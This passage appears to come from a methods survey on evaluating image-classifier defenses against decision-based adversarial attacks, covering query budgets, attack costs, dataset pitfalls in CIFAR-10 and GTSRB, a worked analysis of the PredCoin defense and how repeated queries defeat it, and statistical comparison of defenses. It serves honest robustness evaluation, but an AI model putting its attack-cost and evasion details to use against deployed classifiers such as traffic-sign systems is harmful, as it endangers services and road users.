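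They attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and an adversarially trained one, each with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03. They used HopSkipJump and their own attack, GuidedRay, which uses altered copies of a photograph from the target class to find a promising direction and then searches as RayS does. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Queries per image | HopSkipJump, undefended | HopSkipJump, adversarially trained | GuidedRay, undefended | GuidedRay, adversarially trained |
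|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 14.4 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 8.7 | 1.1 | 31.3 | 2.6 |
| 3,000 | 31.8 | 1.1 | 69.5 | 4.8 |
| 5,000 | 51.8 | 1.2 | 81.0 | 5.7 |

With 500 queries, HopSkipJump fails on 96.5% of images against an undefended network and 99.1% against an adversarially trained one. With 5,000 queries, the difference grows to about 50 percentage points. A small query budget Q therefore makes weak models look strong and hides how much better the strong ones are.

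The best attack can also change with Q. In the same experiments on the undefended network, RayS beat an attack called Bounce by 14.1% to 10.8% at 1,000 queries, but Bounce led by 69.5% to 38.9% at 5,000. An evaluator who chooses the attack that did best in a short pilot run may therefore choose the wrong one for the full test.

Zheng and colleagues varied Q for untargeted, decision-based ℓ∞ attacks on an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50. They kept every image misclassified and measured the mean squared error between it and the original. Sign Flip and RayS reached small errors after relatively few queries. PSBA, which estimates the boundary's direction much as HopSkipJump does, had the steepest early drop in error. Sign-OPT and its predecessor OPT still had large errors after many queries. These curves help compare how fast attacks converge, but they don't give accuracy at any ε. A mean squared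 error of 0.0009 can come from changing every value by 0.03 or from changing a few values by much more, which would break an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03.

For some ImageNet images in the same benchmark, every decision-based attack either failed within 10,000 queries or needed a very large number of queries to succeed. Zheng and colleagues plotted the regions around some of these hard images and found that the images lay far from the decision boundary, whereas easy images were surrounded by many small regions with different labels. Raising Q from 1,000 to 10,000 therefore mostly adds information about the hard images.

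The query budget Q has to include every query. DPAttack, from Liu and colleagues, can choose its block size separately for each image, which takes about 15 queries on an ordinary model and 25 on an adversarially trained one. With a budget of 5 queries, this version succeeded on no images, while the version with a fixed block size succeeded on 20.5%. Liu and colleagues suggest tuning the block size on a few images first and reusing it. This is sensible for an attacker, but an evaluation should report the tuning queries separately, since they would otherwise be left out of the count.

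Besides the number of queries, an attack's success can depend on how many photographs of the target class the attacker has. When Yuan and colleagues gave GuidedRay 30 such photographs instead of one, its success rate on ImageNet within 5,000 queries rose from 40.2% to 77.4%.

### Scores, running time and harder tests

The survey by Suya and colleagues reports that the best label-only targeted attack succeeds about 20% of the time with 10,000 queries, while targeted attacks that see all the scores succeed almost every time. A label-only attack with this common budget can therefore fail on 80% of images even when a score-based attack would succeed on nearly all of them. Most of those failures happen because the attacker cannot see the scores. If the service returns scores, or might later, the label-only figure is the wrong one to quote.

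The survey is also a common source for the advice to run attacks until success levels off. Its evidence comes from transfer attacks, which build an adversarial example on the attacker's own substitute models and then send the finished image to the target. Suya and colleagues ran 11 of them against ImageNet models. Targeted versions conventionally get 40 rounds of local calculation, but most attacks kept improving up to 100. One, MIDI-FGSM, went from under 20% success to nearly 80% when it ran for long enough. It did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM with the same number of rounds, but each of its rounds took about half as long, and it did better when both ran for the same time. The survey therefore also recommends comparing attacks at equal running time.

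An extra round of a transfer attack takes only computing time, but an extra round of a decision-based attack takes queries, which the service can charge for or refuse. The advice therefore carries over fully only if the evaluator wants to know what a patient attacker could eventually do. It is easier to follow in one respect, because a decision-based attack on a model with fixed answers can keep its best image so far, so extra queries never make the result worse. Suya and colleagues found that some transfer attacks, by contrast, got worse if they ran too long, and that success on the substitute models was a poor guide to when to stop.

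A separate experiment in the survey compared two label-only query attacks on an undefended ImageNet network. BayesOpt chooses each new query using a statistical model of all past answers. It succeeded more often when few queries were allowed, but its calculations become very slow as answers accumulate. RayS does almost no calculation between queries, and when Suya and colleagues plotted success against running time, RayS was well ahead. An attacker who pays for each query would prefer BayesOpt, and one with free queries would prefer RayS. A test report should give the number of queries, the running time and the hardware.

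Suya and colleagues also ask for harder tests, again based mainly on the transfer experiments. Untargeted attacks on ordinary models with a generous ε nearly all succeed, so their success rates cannot distinguish good attacks from bad ones. Halving ε from 16/255 to 8/255 brought success below 60%, and on an adversarially trained network the best and worst attacks differed by about 30 percentage points. In the query experiments, the Square Attack's first query, which is random noise chosen without feedback, fooled the undefended network on about 35% of images. An untargeted test on an undefended model therefore partly counts such easy images, most of which a targeted test avoids.

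### Realistic limits and generous ones

The argument for a small Q is that real attackers face limits. Suya and colleagues list rate limits, the price of queries and the wish to avoid suspicion, and Panebianco and colleagues add that a firewall may flag a sudden spike in queries. Suppose a service charges one dollar per 1,000 images. A 10,000-query attack then costs $10 per adversarial image, which may be more than the image is worth to a spammer. If each account may send 1,000 queries a day, the attack takes ten days, or one day with ten accounts, so the rate limit's strength depends on how well the service stops attackers from opening many accounts. Prices also limit researchers' experiments. Liu and colleagues compared their attack with only one rival on commercial services because the calls were expensive.

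These limits do much less against an efficient attack. DPAttack needed 10 to 20 queries per success on those services, which would cost one or two cents at the price above and fall well within the daily limit. The number of queries needed per success has fallen quickly, so a defense that relies on Q = 1,000 being realistic may fail against the next attack. Some attackers also face no query limit. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model running in a secure enclave on the attacker's own machine. The enclave, a protected part of the processor, hides the weights, but attackers can query the model as often as they like.

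The strongest reason for a generous Q is that it shows whether a defense stops attacks or only slows them down. Zheng and colleagues tested two kinds of defense on ImageNet with targeted attacks and up to 100,000 queries. Adversarial training reduced the success rate, but the number of queries per success stayed about the same as on an ordinary network. When random noise was added to each input, attacks needed more queries but ended up almost as successful as without the defense. Their figures for particular attacks need some caution, because they report that RayS succeeded on more than 70% of images under every defense, whereas Yuan and colleagues found that it had no targeted success on an undefended ImageNet network after 5,000 queries, even at ε = 0.2. The larger query budget and the choice of target labels may each explain part of this gap.

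A defense that only slows an attack can look robust when the query budget is small. For example, a defense that flips a quarter of the answers at random forces HopSkipJump to send about four times as many queries. If that were its only effect, 5,000 queries against the defended model would achieve roughly what 1,250 achieve without the defense. By interpolation from the table above, the attack's success rate at 5,000 queries would fall from 52% to about 12%. An evaluation that stopped there would report that about 88% of images survived, yet an attacker with 20,000 queries would be back at 52%. Making the attack need about four times as many queries may well be worthwhile, particularly for a service that charges for them, but it is a different claim from robustness.

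A sensible evaluation uses two values of the query budget Q. One should match the service's prices and limits, and the other should be large enough for the attack success rate to level off, or as large as the evaluator can run. Plotting the success rate against Q shows the results between these two values. Where the service bans accounts for suspicious queries, the evaluation should also consider the attacker's loss from each flagged query.

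### What the evaluation itself costs

Generous budgets are expensive for the evaluator as well. A moderate test might use 1,000 images, 10,000 queries per image, 4 attacks, 2 datasets and 3 models:

1,000 × 10,000 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 240 million model calls.

A graphics processor that classifies 2,000 images per second would take about 33 hours to answer these 240 million queries. A service that charges one dollar per 1,000 images would cost $240,000, which is why researchers run nearly all large tests on their own copies of models. Targeted attacks with 100,000 queries would raise the total to 2.4 billion. Repeating the original test five times, as a randomized defense may require, would take 1.2 billion queries, and a defense that classifies 100 noisy copies of each input before answering would multiply the number of classifications by another 100.

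If the model always gives the same answer to the same image, the evaluator can save queries without changing the result. The evaluator can skip images the model already gets wrong, which count as errors without an attack. One run to the largest Q also gives the results for every smaller Q, unless the attack plans its steps around the total. If only the accuracy at one ε matters, the attack can stop on each image as soon as it succeeds. In the GuidedRay test on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, successful attacks took 1,628 queries on average and 19% of attacks used all 5,000, so stopping early reduced the average to about 2,270 queries per image. With early stopping, however, the evaluator can't report the curve of accuracy over ε or the median distance.

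An evaluator who only needs to find the images that survive every attack can run the strong attack that takes the least compute first and try the others only on the survivors. If the first attack leaves 190 of 1,000 images, three more attacks add 570 image runs instead of 3,000. However, the evaluator cannot report every attack's success rate on the full sample. This shortcut also fails for stateful defenses, because their memory of the first attack can affect the second.

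Using 1,000 images instead of a full test set is usually safe too. Zheng and colleagues drew five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class. Success rates and average query counts barely changed between sets, although results for individual images varied widely.

Other ways to save compute make the model look safer than it is. Reducing Q does this most directly, and dropping an attack can do it if that attack would have broken images that the others missed. Shrinking the images speeds up classification but also makes them harder to attack, as the resizing experiment showed.

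## Choosing datasets: CIFAR-10, GTSRB, MNIST and ImageNet

Tests of defenses against decision-based attacks often use one or more of CIFAR-10, GTSRB, MNIST and ImageNet. The choice of dataset can make a defense look better or worse, because datasets differ in image size, number of classes, reliability of labels, and how far their images lie from the decision boundary of an undefended network.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Image size | Values per image | Training images | Test images | Typical clean accuracy |
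|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, gray | 10 | 28 × 28 | 784 | 60,000 | 10,000 | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles, color | 10 | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 92–95% |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs, color | 43 | varies, usually scaled to 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 39,209 | 12,630 | 98–99% |
| ImageNet | photographs of all kinds, color | 1,000 | usually 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 | 73–81% |

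The lower clean accuracies are those of the undefended networks in *PredCoin* (Guo, Yadlapalli and colleagues, 2021), which tested a defense on all four datasets. The higher ones come from *Closing the Gap* (2023), which also studies defenses against query-based attacks, and *On Configurable Defense against Adversarial Example Attacks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2018).

MNIST is useful for checking that an attack runs, but results on it are a poor guide to how a defense will perform on photographs. Most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a defense that rounds each pixel to black or white erases most small changes and leaves the digit readable. Rounding a photograph this way would destroy most of its detail. ImageNet is the most demanding of the four datasets and requires by far the most computation, which is why many papers rely mainly on CIFAR-10.

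### GTSRB: thousands of pictures of a few hundred signs

Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues built GTSRB from about ten hours of video filmed from a car on German roads (*Man vs. Computer*, 2012). As the car passed a sign, the camera took a series of pictures of it, called a track. They dropped tracks with fewer than 30 pictures and classes with fewer than nine tracks, then kept 30 evenly spaced pictures from each remaining track. This left 51,840 pictures of about 1,700 signs. The Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, which hosts the dataset, states that each physical sign appears in only one track, so the 12,630 test pictures show 421 signs.

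Neighboring pictures in a GTSRB track, which shows a single physical sign, can be nearly identical, and a model tends to get them right or wrong together. The best algorithm in the original competition, a committee of neural networks, classified 99.46% of the test pictures correctly. More than 15% of its errors came from one overexposed right-of-way sign, which it misclassified in half the pictures. An attack that easily fools a model on one picture of a sign will probably fool it on the next one too.

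Stallkamp and colleagues put each track entirely in either the training set or the test set. If an evaluator pools the pictures and splits them again at random, the model will see almost every test sign during training. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a similar problem in two mapping datasets whose training and test sets contain the same locations. Measured performance dropped significantly once researchers separated the locations. Guo and colleagues trained on 35,288 GTSRB pictures, 90% of the official training set. If they picked the other 10% at random for validation, nearly all of those pictures would show signs the model had already seen. The official test set would not have this problem.

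GTSRB's 43 classes are also very unequal in size. About a third of the pictures show speed limits, while a class with only nine tracks has about two signs in the test set. Plain accuracy therefore depends heavily on speed limits. *Efficient and Low-Footprint Object Classification using Spatial Contrast* (2023) instead uses macro F1, which weights every class equally. *DARTS* (2018) leaves the test set unchanged but adds altered copies of training pictures until each class has 2,000. Because such training choices change the model, two papers that report results "on GTSRB" may have attacked quite different classifiers.

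GTSRB pictures range from 15 × 15 to 250 × 250 pixels, and scaling them to 32 × 32 discards detail from the large ones and interpolates the small ones. Most attacks then alter the scaled picture. A 15 × 15 picture has only 225 pixels, so many possible changes to its 1,024-pixel enlargement cannot be produced by changing the original. If a service does the scaling itself, the evaluator should run the attack on the unscaled picture. The target size also varies between papers. Cennamo, Freeman and Kummert (2019), in *A Statistical Defense Approach for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, scaled GTSRB to 46 × 46, where the same ℓ2 budget is stricter than at the 32 × 32 used by Guo and colleagues.

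### CIFAR-10: wrong labels, near-duplicates and visible changes

CIFAR-10 is simpler to sample, since its test set has exactly 1,000 images of each class, but some of its labels are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels, showed each flagged image to five people, and counted a label as an error if fewer than three agreed with it. They confirmed 54 errors among CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images (0.54%), 15 among MNIST's 10,000 (0.15%) and 2,916 among ImageNet's 50,000 (5.83%). These are minimum figures, because people checked only the flagged images.

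A wrong label can make an evaluator count a correct answer as a successful attack. Suppose the dataset labels a picture of a cat as a dog and the model also answers "dog". The evaluator counts the image as correctly classified, and if the attack then changes the model's answer to "cat", the evaluator counts the attack as successful. A sample of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images would contain about five wrong labels, which hardly matters, but an ImageNet sample of the same size would contain about 58.

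Some CIFAR-10 test images also closely resemble training images. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, used a network to find the most similar training image for each test image, then inspected the closest pairs by eye. They found 286 test images with a duplicate in the training set and another 39 with a duplicate in the test set, which together make up 3.25% of the test set. Most pairs came from the same original photograph, with a shift in color or position. An ordinary network misclassified none of the test images with training duplicates, but 5.3% of the whole test set.

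Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images and released the result as ciFAIR. The error rates of six networks rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points, and only two networks swapped places in the ranking. Researchers have also found near-duplicates in ImageNet, but *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports that removing near-duplicates from several test sets barely changed its results.

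None of these experiments involved attacks. An adversarially trained network learns from altered versions of its training images, so it may resist attacks on duplicates of those images better than attacks on new ones. But the effect can't be large. If a network correctly classified half of all images under attack, including every image with a training duplicate, the duplicates would add about 1.4 points to its accuracy under attack. Testing on ciFAIR avoids this effect.

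Changes within the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 may not always leave an image's true class clear to a person. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 74% accuracy at this budget under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks. They showed people some of the attacked images that had fooled the network. From this small study, they estimate that people would give the original label to only about 90% of attacked images, because the other 10% no longer fit it. A classifier that agreed with people on every image would therefore score about 90%.

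*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports a similar problem with CIFAR-100 and another robust model. Successful attacks within 8/255 "not infrequently" changed what people saw, but the paper gives no count. A third study, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), found that at 8/255 people could tell more than 80% of the time that an image had been altered. This is weaker evidence against the budget, since people can notice that a picture of a horse has been altered and still recognize the horse.

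The 10% figure probably does not apply to undefended networks. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that images made by attacking a robust network fool people more easily. An undefended CIFAR-10 network usually fails after a change much too small to affect what people see in the image. The budget of 8/255 is therefore acceptable for CIFAR-10, but differences between very strong defenses partly reflect how they label images that people find ambiguous. The budget needs a separate check for traffic signs, especially speed limits, whose meaning depends on a few blurred digits. Speed limit signs accounted for more than 70% of the best human participant's errors on unaltered GTSRB images.

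### A worked case: PredCoin

PredCoin adds a small detector network to an existing classifier. The detector takes the classifier's three highest confidence scores, in descending order, and estimates whether the query is an ordinary image or a probe that an attack sends near the decision boundary, where the top two scores are almost equal. If the estimate reaches a set threshold, PredCoin returns the second-best label half the time and the best label otherwise. Guo and colleagues trained the detector on ordinary images and on images from HopSkipJump's probing step.

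Near the boundary, the top two labels are usually the correct one and a wrong one, so swapping them turns a successful probe into a failed one and vice versa. With a swap probability of one half, a flagged probe is equally likely to count for or against its direction, so on average it contributes nothing. On CIFAR-10, the detector missed 2.4% of HopSkipJump's probes, which still received the classifier's own label. By the formula for random answers given earlier, an attacker left with 2.4% of the useful signal would need roughly 1,700 times as many probes for the same accuracy.

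The detector also flags some ordinary images, and only half of the flagged images get the second label. On CIFAR-10 it flagged 2.16% of ordinary images, which should lower clean accuracy by about 1.1 points, and the measured loss was 1.16 points. On ImageNet the loss was 6.31 points, so the detector must have flagged at least one in eight ordinary images.

Guo and colleagues tested PredCoin with the Boundary Attack, Sign-OPT, Sign Flip and HopSkipJump. Each attack was untargeted and ran on 1,000 correctly classified test images, drawn at random and evenly across the classes, with 30,000 and 50,000 queries per image. The table gives the median ℓ2 distance under HopSkipJump with 30,000 queries.

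| Dataset | Undefended | With PredCoin | Increase | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.510 | 2.851 | 1.9 times | 0.17 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.098 | 0.564 | 5.8 times | 1.16 points |
| GTSRB | 0.462 | 1.854 | 4.0 times | 0.36 points |
| ImageNet | 1.019 | 8.425 | 8.3 times | 6.31 points |

The undefended CIFAR-10 figure is consistent with the 0.13 that Chen and colleagues measured after 20,000 queries, so the attack seems to have worked properly. HopSkipJump was also the strongest of the four attacks against the defended CIFAR-10 network under ℓ2, where Sign Flip's median distance was 2.423.

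When HopSkipJump's query limit rose from 30,000 to 50,000, its median distance on the CIFAR-10 network defended by PredCoin fell from 0.564 to 0.431, but only from 0.098 to 0.094 on the undefended network. The attack on the defended network was still improving at 30,000 queries, so part of PredCoin's benefit at that limit comes from slowing the attack.

Guo and colleagues also tried two attacks designed to defeat PredCoin, both on CIFAR-10. In the first, the attacker knows the detector's weights and changes the length of each probe until the detector no longer flags it. The attacker could do this for only about 6% of probes, and the longer probes give a worse estimate of the boundary's direction. The attack did worse than the ordinary versions in most settings, though not for Sign Flip under ℓ2.

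The second attack sends every query k times. The probability that a flagged query gets the same answer all k times is (½)^(k−1), or about 6% for k = 5. The attacker can therefore work out which queries the detector flags and use this to guide the attack. From about k = 5, PredCoin no longer disrupted the attack.

Guo and colleagues reply that identical queries are easy to detect and that the adversarial examples fool the model only half the time. The first reply conflicts with their own assumptions, because PredCoin sees only the current query and they criticize defenses that remember queries on the grounds that an attacker may control many accounts. As for the second, a model that is fooled only half the time has little protection if the attacker can submit the image again.

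They also propose a version without randomness. It adds up the outputs of the classifier's first layer and swaps the labels of a flagged query if the last digit of the sum is even. Identical queries then always get identical answers, and the repeated-query attack failed for every k they tried. But a tiny change to the image would probably alter that last digit, so an attacker could get varying answers again by making an invisible change to each copy. A test with identical copies therefore does not show whether this version works.

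### Every dataset needs its own undefended baseline

Suppose an evaluator sets ε = 0.5 for both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB because images in both datasets have 3,072 values. The undefended GTSRB network has a median distance of 0.462, so HopSkipJump succeeds within the budget on just over half of the images. The CIFAR-10 network defended with PredCoin has a median distance of 0.564, so the attack succeeds on just under half. Accuracy on these samples is close to 50% for both networks, even though only one is defended.

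After 30,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median ℓ∞ distance was 0.035 on the undefended GTSRB network and 0.006 on the undefended CIFAR-10 network. At the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 (0.031), the attack would therefore fail on more than half of the GTSRB images, even without a defense.

A score on a new dataset therefore means little until the evaluator has run the same attack, with the same images, ε and Q, on the same network without the defense. With the dataset and classifier held fixed, PredCoin's effect is the difference between 0.098 and 0.564 on CIFAR-10, and between 0.462 and 1.854 on GTSRB. A paper that reports only the defended GTSRB network could credit the defense with most of the images' natural distance from the boundary.

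Baselines do not explain why GTSRB images lie farther from the boundary. Guo and colleagues used a 50-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a plain 8-layer network for GTSRB, so the dataset and the model changed together. Two other results are weak evidence that architecture alone does not account for the gap, which is a factor of 4.7. When Guo and colleagues ran HopSkipJump on six undefended ImageNet networks with different architectures, the median ℓ2 distances ranged only from 0.82 to 1.15. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, also found on 100 test images that the training method affected boundary distance much more than architecture or test accuracy did.

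Architecture alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but the two networks' training may also have differed. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) likewise found that undefended networks were less robust on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST and GTSRB, which suggests that the dataset matters.

Differences in clean accuracy can further confuse comparisons between datasets. Cennamo and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with 76.83% clean accuracy and a GTSRB classifier with 92.88%. After a simple one-step gradient attack, the CIFAR-10 classifier was still right on 21.08% of images and the GTSRB classifier on 42.19%, about twice as many. As a share of clean accuracy, these are about 27% and 45%, a ratio of only 1.7, so part of the apparent difference in robustness came from the CIFAR-10 classifier's lower clean accuracy.

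An evaluator can measure how much the dataset itself affects accuracy under attack by training the same architecture in the same way on both datasets and attacking both networks undefended. This requires one extra training run, which takes little compute for 32 × 32 images.

### Which images, and how many

If a share p of n independent, randomly drawn images survives an attack, the 95% margin of error is about

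1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The margin is widest at p = 50%, where it takes these values:

| Images in the sample | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 200 | ±6.9 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point |

A sample of 100 images is enough to show that adversarial training moves the decision boundary a long way, as in the experiments by Paiton and colleagues. It is too small to distinguish a defense that protects 50% of images from one that protects 55%. Even with two separate samples of 1,000 images each, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.4 points.

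Comparing two defenses on the same images usually gives a much smaller margin of error, because images that both protect or both fail to protect don't affect the difference. Suppose the first defense protects 500 of 1,000 images and the second protects 540. If 40 images are protected only by the first and 80 only by the second, the difference is 4 points with a margin of about ±2.1, which is clear evidence that the second is better. McNemar's test makes this comparison using only the images on which the two defenses differ. Stallkamp and colleagues used it to compare traffic sign classifiers.

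GTSRB images are not independent, because the dataset contains multiple pictures of each physical sign, grouped into tracks. In a random sample of 1,000 test pictures, each picture has an average of about 2.3 others of the same sign. If the results for two pictures of one sign have a correlation of 0.3, an illustrative value, the sample is equivalent to about 590 independent pictures, and its margin of error grows from ±3.1 to about ±4 points. McNemar's test will also give p-values that are too small. Taking one picture per sign would solve this, but the official test set has only 421 signs, and its pictures are shuffled to hide the tracks. An evaluator could instead hold out whole tracks from the training set, where the tracks are marked.

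Evaluators also choose whether to balance classes. Guo and colleagues spread their images evenly, with 100 per class on CIFAR-10, one per class on ImageNet and about 23 per class on GTSRB. An even sample gives every class equal weight, so its accuracy can differ from a random sample's when classes are unequal in size. Suppose a model under attack correctly classifies 40% of speed limit pictures and 60% of other pictures. A random GTSRB sample would give an accuracy of about 53%, since a third of the pictures show speed limits. An even sample would give about 56%, since speed limits make up only 8 of the 43 classes. Either method is defensible, but a report should name the one it uses and preferably give both figures.

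Guo and colleagues used only correctly classified images, so accuracy under attack is their survival rate multiplied by clean accuracy. A 50% survival rate means 49% accuracy for their undefended GTSRB network but 36.5% for their undefended ImageNet network. Comparing several models only on images that all of them classify correctly favors easy images, which probably lie farther from the decision boundary. It is safer to draw one random sample for all models and count each model's initial mistakes as errors.

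The evaluator should also publish the list of images. Some papers, such as *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack*, use the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images. This sample is easy to reproduce but less suitable if the developers tuned their defense on those images. *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Vo, 2023) runs decision-based attacks on a balanced set and separately on a set of "hard" images. A hard set can reveal attacks that get stuck, but the success rate on it is not an estimate for the whole dataset.

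Targeted attacks spread a sample of images much more thinly than untargeted ones. With n classes there are n(n − 1) pairs of true and target labels, which is 90 for CIFAR-10 and 1,806 for GTSRB. With one target per image, a thousand images give about 11 attacks per pair on CIFAR-10 and fewer than one on GTSRB. An evaluator interested in particular misclassifications should therefore choose those pairs in advance.

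### What GTSRB adds to CIFAR-10, and what neither can show

Papers in this field have long tested on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. *RED-Attack* (2019), for example, used them to study a decision-based attack limited to 1,000 queries. Attacking GTSRB takes almost the same amount of compute as attacking CIFAR-10, and it tests whether a defense works on images that lie farther from the decision boundary. It also tests whether a setting tuned on CIFAR-10, such as PredCoin's detection threshold, needs retuning for 43 classes of unequal size. Since clean accuracy on GTSRB is close to 100%, the survival rate of correctly classified images is almost the same as accuracy under attack.

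Unlike CIFAR-10, GTSRB has a natural ranking of mistakes by the harm they could cause. Luo and colleagues point out that mistaking a yield sign for a stop sign does little harm, while mistaking a stop sign for a yield sign may cause a serious accident. An untargeted test counts the two errors equally, so a useful GTSRB evaluation would add a few targeted attacks on dangerous pairs of signs.

Neither dataset shows how well these attacks would work on a road. The attacks change the pixels of a picture already cropped around a sign, whereas a person with a sticker can change only the sign itself, which the car's camera records from several distances and angles. It is also unclear how an attacker would send a car's classifier 30,000 pictures of one sign and read the labels it returns.

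Tests on 32 × 32 images from CIFAR-10 and GTSRB can't show how a defense behaves on larger images or with many more classes. PredCoin lowered clean accuracy by 0.36 points on GTSRB and 1.16 on CIFAR-10, but by more than six on ImageNet.

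## What accuracy under attack measures, and the alternatives

Accuracy under attack looks like a property of a model, but it also depends on the attack, the two budgets and the sample. Let d(x) be the size of the smallest successful change that an attack finds for image x within Q queries, and let d(x) = 0 if the model already gets x wrong. For a sample of n images,

accuracy under attack = (number of images with d(x) > ε) / n.

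If a model always gives the same answer for the same image, increasing ε cannot raise accuracy under attack, and neither can increasing Q if the attack keeps the best image it has found. For a randomized defense, d(x) is unreliable until the evaluator has checked each adversarial example several times.

The choice of attack can matter more than the choice of defense. *RayS* (2020), which introduced the attack of that name, tested five CIFAR-10 defenses based on adversarial training. It used 1,000 images, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 and up to 40,000 queries per image. The table gives accuracy in percent. PGD is a standard white-box attack that follows the gradient, here for 100 steps.

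| Defense | Clean | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | RayS | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.4 | 85.1 | 76.8 | 54.0 | 50.6 |
| TRADES | 85.4 | 84.0 | 71.6 | 57.3 | 56.3 |
| Sensible adversarial training | 91.9 | 88.2 | 66.6 | 42.5 | 60.1 |
| Feature scattering | 91.3 | 87.1 | 70.0 | 44.5 | 70.4 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 91.0 | 84.2 | 70.5 | 46.9 | 75.3 |

Sign-OPT, which suits ℓ2, breaks so few images here that accuracy under it is close to clean accuracy. Sensible adversarial training ranks first under Sign-OPT but last under RayS. Adversarial interpolation looks by far the strongest under PGD, with 75.3% accuracy, but RayS lowers this to 46.9% using only the model's predicted labels. Carlini and colleagues treat a gradient-free attack beating a gradient-based one as strong evidence that the defense is hiding its gradients rather than resisting attacks.

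Every figure in the table is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so averaging a row makes no sense. Standard adversarial training averages 72.0% over the three label-only attacks, but its accuracy under RayS is 54.0%, so its true robust accuracy can be no higher than that. Croce and colleagues criticize an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for reporting such averages. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as correct only if it survives every attack. This can give a lower number than any single attack does. For example, if two attacks each break a different half of the images, accuracy is 50% under each attack but 0% when both are counted.

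### Two defenses and ten images

Even with a perfect attack, one accuracy figure can hide most of what distinguishes two defenses. Suppose an evaluator attacks defenses A and B on the same ten images and finds these smallest distances, sorted by size:

- A: 0, 0, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0
- B: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8, 2.0

A misclassifies two images before any attack, and B misclassifies none. The table compares them on several measures.

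| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 100% | B |
| Accuracy at ε = 0.2 | 80% | 80% | tie |
| Accuracy at ε = 0.5 | 80% | 50% | A |
| Accuracy at ε = 1.0 | 0% | 40% | B |
| Median distance | 0.80 | 0.65 | A |
| Mean distance | 0.67 | 0.88 | B |

The two robustness curves cross twice. B leads at very small budgets because its clean accuracy is higher, A leads from 0.3 until just below 0.8, and B leads again from there on. A paper proposing A could truthfully report 80% against B's 50%, and one proposing B could report 40% against A's 0%.

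A's accuracy at ε = 0.5 is 80%, the same as its clean accuracy. Its attack success rate is therefore zero, and the test shows only that the attack needs a perturbation larger than 0.5 to fool A. At ε = 1.0 A scores 0%, but it would also score 0% if all its distances were 0.01. Scores near clean accuracy or zero give little information about a defense, and differences between models there can depend on a few images.

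This also happens with real defenses. In 2020, Dong, Fu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, attacked eight CIFAR-10 models with BIM, a gradient attack much like PGD. At the standard budget of 8/255, the undefended network had 0.0% accuracy and the same network with JPEG-compressed inputs had 3.2%. Compression raised the median distance from 0.002 to 0.008, so the attacker's changes had to be about four times larger, but this was still far too little to withstand the standard budget.

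### Do rankings of real defenses change?

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) give a clear example within ordinary budgets in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*. They ran PGD on the full CIFAR-10 test set against small networks that other researchers had trained in different ways. The table shows their error rates converted to accuracy in percent. KW trains a network to minimize a provable bound on its worst-case error, and the two MMR methods push the decision boundary away from the training images.

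| ℓ∞ budget | Adversarial training | KW | MMR + adversarial training | MMR-Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62 | 57 | 58 | 46 |
| 4/255 | 32 | 43 | 37 | 26 |
| 8/255 | 8 | 27 | 16 | 9 |

Adversarial training is best at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. The networks are small and weak by current standards, so the changes in ranking matter more than the exact figures. Risse and colleagues also prove that testing at a few budgets ε can't rule out such changes. For any two separate sets of budgets, they can construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier is better at every budget in the first set and the other is better at every budget in the second. Of the 22 robustness papers they reviewed from three major conferences, 12 reported only one budget.

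A fixed budget can also shape the defense. For two models trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST (small gray pictures of clothes), the robustness curve changed slope at about the ε used in training. Risse and colleagues suggest that training may have moved the boundary only just past the tested budget. A model would get full credit for this in a score at that ε, but the curve would show it.

Dong and colleagues proposed robustness curves as the fair way to compare defenses. Their benchmark covers 15 attacks and 16 defenses, eight on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet. For every attack-defense pair, they plot accuracy against ε with the number of steps or queries fixed, and accuracy against that number with ε fixed. For attacks that need ε in advance, the first curve takes many runs, because each image requires a search for the smallest ε that works.

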